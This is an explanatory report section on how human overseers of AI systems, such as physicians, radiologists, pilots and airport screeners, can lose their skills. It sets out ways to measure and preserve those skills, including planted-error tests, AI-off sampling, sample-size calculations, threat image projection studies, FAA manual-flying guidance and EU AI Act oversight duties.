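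Overseers who keep only the old skills that catch the current model's misses take a risk, because those misses change with every new model and an expert may need years to build a skill. A radiologist who stopped looking for one kind of tumour because the AI always found it would be poorly prepared for a new model that sometimes missed it. Giving up a skill is safer when a machine can check the result independently, as Lean does with the steps of a proof, than when the only evidence is that the last model performed well.

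## How can overseers keep their skill, and how would a loss be noticed?

An overseer's skill can fade without any change in what the overseer and the AI achieve together. Suppose an AI checker catches 80% of the serious errors in a chatbot's answers, and a physician independently catches 70%. Six errors in a hundred slip past both. Over the next few years the physician's catch rate falls to 40%, but a new checker catches 90%. The share that slips past both is now

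(1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06

or six in a hundred, as before. Anyone who looked only at the combined results would think nothing had changed, until the new checker failed or met a kind of error it could not recognise.

Greengrass gives another reason not to judge people's skill by their AI-assisted work. Two clinicians can reach the same decision with AI after doing very different amounts of thinking, and the extra effort that slows a clinician down can also help them remember what the case taught them. An organisation has to test overseers without showing them the AI's answer to find out what they can still do.

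### Three ways to test overseers

The most direct test for lost skill is to switch the AI off for a random share of ordinary cases. The selection has to be random because staff might otherwise keep the AI for the difficult ones. In colonoscopy, the hospital then only has to count how often doctors find an adenoma. When staff judge chatbot answers, a panel has to work out afterwards which of their verdicts were right. That takes more expert time, and it works only if the panel has kept its own skill.

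A developer can also test a physician with planted errors. It takes answers that several experts have approved, changes a dose or deletes a warning sign, and adds them to the physician's usual queue, so it knows the correct verdict in advance. Showing the AI's verdict on only some of these answers also lets the developer distinguish lost skill from automation bias. A physician who catches errors when the verdict is hidden but misses similar ones after the AI has approved the answer still has the skill. In a clinic, the system would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

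Overseers could also rate the same set of answers every year, so that a change in the difficulty of the answers cannot explain a change in the scores. But people may remember the answers, and some of the verdicts will go out of date, as Collins found when physicists changed their minds about why detectors belong underground. Physicians also rate the same answer differently by chance. If they rate the set twice within a few weeks at the start, the developer learns how much their verdicts vary before their skill has had time to change.

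The best test depends on the overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails from detecting its errors. Cases without AI test whether overseers could take over, and planted errors test whether they notice mistakes. People can be good at one and poor at the other. In Casner's simulator, every pilot noticed the lagging altimeter, but most still strayed from their altitude.

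### How many cases does a test need?

A small test can easily miss a real decline. The number of cases needed in each period, n, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the success rate in the first period and p₂ is the rate in the second. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ if it has really happened. For a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, about the size that the Polish study reported, the calculation is

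7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036 ≈ 810

| Test | Fall to detect | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies with the AI off | From 28% to 22% | About 810 |
| Planted errors, new ones each time | From 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| Planted errors, the same ones each time | From 80% to 70% | About 150 |

The last row assumes that the physician newly misses 15% of the errors and newly catches 5%. Testing with the same errors twice requires fewer cases because the difficulty stays the same. The planted-error test in the second row requires fewer cases than the colonoscopy comparison mainly because it is meant to detect a fall of ten points instead of six. To detect a fall from 80% to 74%, a developer would need about 770 planted errors in each period.

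Planting errors helps mainly because serious errors are rare. If one answer in a hundred contains one, a physician has to check about 29,000 answers to see 290 serious errors. If the developer plants errors in 3% of answers, the physician sees that many planted errors in fewer than 10,000 answers, which still takes about 200 working days at 50 answers a day.

A single doctor does too few colonoscopies for a test of skill without AI. The test needs 810 AI-free examinations in each period, so a hospital that switches the AI off for one examination in ten would have to do about 8,100 per period. Even the Polish study, which pooled 19 doctors, had fewer than 810 in each period. Pooling can reveal that a department has got worse, but it cannot reliably show which doctors have.

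### What airports learned from planting threats

Airport security officers search X-ray images for weapons and bombs that almost never appear. To test the officers, many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When an officer presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it had inserted one.

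Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport. The software was set to insert threats into 2.9% of images. The data cover 1.2 million inserted threats and 728 officers.

The researchers first asked whether the scores were consistent. They repeatedly split each officer's results into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed. From this they estimated *reliability*, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences and not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

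k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A test of about 100 images had a reliability of 0.7 when officers caught fewer than 90% of the threats on average. The formula gives 0.82 for 200 images. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the officer.

A test that ranks people fairly well may still be poor at tracking one person over time. If an officer's catch rate fell from 80% to 70%, an airport that used 100 images in each period would detect the fall less than 40% of the time.

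Over the four years, officers' scores rose and the test became less reliable, because officers who catch nearly everything are hard to tell apart. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per officer, more than any officer had seen. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. If a developer reuses planted errors to test overseers, the overseers may also come to recognise them, which could hide a real decline in skill.

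Officers who scored higher on the inserted images were also better at finding real threats. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and officers found 79% of the items. The odds of passing a covert test were almost 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in an officer's score. But officers caught a larger share of the inserted threats than of the real items, perhaps because some inserted images look artificial. A physician who catches 90% of planted errors may likewise catch a smaller share of a chatbot's own errors, especially if a person wrote the planted ones and they look clumsy.

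The airport's system did not measure false alarms properly, so an officer who reported every bag would have scored 100%. A developer can avoid this problem by also including answers that experts agree are sound and counting how often the physician rejects them.

Planted threats may also help officers stay attentive. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and the planted images make threats less rare and give officers regular feedback. However, officers may assume a suspicious bag is harmless once the system indicates that it inserted nothing. This is one reason Buser and colleagues recommend continuing the covert tests.

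### Practising without AI

A test can reveal a decline, but overseers also need a way to prevent one. Some evidence for regular unassisted practice comes from the studies of pilots' recent hand-flying. The researchers measured how well pilots flew without automation, which is the right outcome to measure, but they did not assign the practice at random.

When the AI is good, practising without it on real patients can put them at risk. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year left the AI off for a tenth of them, it would find about 14 fewer cancers in those screenings. Radiologists could instead practise on old mammograms whose outcomes they can look up afterwards, which would take time but put no patient at risk.

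Another way to practise is to record one's own judgment before seeing the AI's. The physician with the queue of chatbot answers would mark each one and lock the verdict before seeing the AI checker's. The patient or user still gets the benefit of the AI, and the developer gets an unassisted verdict on every answer. The main drawback is the extra time this takes. People may also try less hard when they know help is coming, so these verdicts could underestimate what the physician can do when nobody else will check.

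The evidence for answering before seeing the AI's answer mostly concerns immediate accuracy. In an experiment by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did better with GPT-4 whether they answered before or after it, but the experiment did not test whether either order preserved their skill. Go players who compare their own moves with a program's have improved over several years, but they also get a clear result from every game.

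Simulator-style checks let overseers practise on rare failures as well as ordinary cases. A physician, for example, might spend an afternoon reviewing difficult chatbot answers, some with errors that no current model makes. At the rate of the physicians who wrote *ClinConsensus*, writing a set of 150 good cases would take 1,200 to 2,400 hours. Altering answers that experts have already checked should take much less time.

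### Tools that leave the thinking to people

A different approach is to change the AI system so that people keep thinking while they use it. Greengrass proposes a system that shows clinicians what information is missing, keeps alternative diagnoses in view and sometimes prompts them to check a conclusion. It never tells them that their reasoning is good enough, because judging that is one of the skills they need to keep. The proposal also includes occasional checks with the AI off.

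Greengrass's design is a proposal, so its effect on lasting skill is still unknown. The closest evidence comes from learners in the Turkish school, where the tutor that withheld answers avoided the harm that ordinary GPT-4 did but did not improve later test scores. Showing fact-checkers evidence without the AI's verdict made them more accurate on the sentences they were checking, but that does not show whether they would keep their skill.

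Asking for reasons can also make people defensive. Greengrass wants to keep the record of clinicians' reasoning separate from any assessment of their competence, because people who fear a bad mark will hide their doubts. Some airports, by contrast, reward or penalise officers according to their scores on threat images. An employer could use planted errors for formal tests and leave the reasoning record to the clinician, who might otherwise write down only the reasons that look good.

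Overseers also need work that holds their attention. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the system's typical mistakes or deciding borderline cases. The workshops were small and examined how the work felt, without measuring skill. But borderline cases probably also give more practice at judging than a long run of obviously right answers.

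### Passing the skill on

Newcomers first need to acquire the skill. Apprenticeship lets them watch what experts do as well as hear what they say. This matters because surgeons who tried to explain a colonoscopy thoroughly left out about half the steps. The builders of the TEA laser picked up unspoken knowledge this way, but their case does not show how long people keep it once AI takes over the work. Apprenticeship also takes senior experts' time and requires junior posts where people still do the work themselves.

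Developers can also record experts' decisions while the experts still have the skill. For example, they could have physicians judge several hundred answers without AI, draw out their reasons through interviews or contrasting cases, and keep the disagreements as well as the majority verdicts. These records give later trainees examples to learn from and give the developer a baseline for later comparison, though they don't keep the experts in practice.

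Testing people's skill before they start using a system is most urgent, because nobody can collect that baseline later. Without one, nobody could say how much skill Casner's pilots or the accounting firm's staff had lost. A hospital about to introduce an AI system can still test its doctors first.

### What regulators ask of airlines

Aviation shows how hard it is to turn advice about practice into a habit. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to practice flying by hand, for example when the workload was low, but did not require it. Later that year the agency issued a binding rule that added exercises to simulator training, such as flying departures and arrivals by hand and coping with unreliable speed readings. Airlines had until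 2019 to comply.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had not checked whether its alert had led to more manual flying. Of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited, two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide data confirmed this.

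The auditors also found that formal checks can miss the skill they are supposed to test. The rules let pilots use various levels of automation during evaluations, and a pilot who conducted them for the FAA said most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. A physician taking a test of judgment would have the same reason to consult a chatbot.

The FAA's later, nonbinding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and that airlines regularly evaluate how well pilots do it. It also recommends unexpected exercises, because pilots know many standard ones so well that these may not measure their underlying skill. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Anyone setting a quota for physicians who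 work with AI would need similar evidence.

### What medicine and the EU ask of overseers

Medical bodies have begun to address skill loss too. Bennett, Wild and colleagues wrote *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026), a position statement on heart ultrasound for the British Society of Echocardiography. It lists deskilling among its main concerns. As a remedy, it proposes education in handling data, interpreting AI models and assuring quality, and it recommends that clinicians keep the final decision. These measures are sensible, but learning how a model works does not by itself keep someone in practice at reading scans. Members of the group behind Europe's guidance on endoscopy training think it is too early to say when trainees should start using AI.

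The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

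Neither article requires overseers to practise without AI or to take regular tests. A regulator could argue that "competence" includes the ability to find errors unaided, but an employer could also cite a certificate from years ago as proof of it. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much either, since the warning in Vicente and Matute's experiment only partly protected people from the AI's errors. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Hospital staff may have too little time to question even a well-designed system.

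These duties have not started yet, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027 respectively. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

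Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it sets no standard for the experts who rate answers while a developer is training a model. It is unclear whether developers test these experts' unassisted skill over time. OpenAI has published scores for physicians who answered health questions without AI, but only as a one-time comparison with its models. HealthBench's published ratings can't show whether individual physicians got worse at judging the same cases, because no physician judged a case twice. A developer could start by having some of its raters judge the same answers again each year without AI, and publishing the results.
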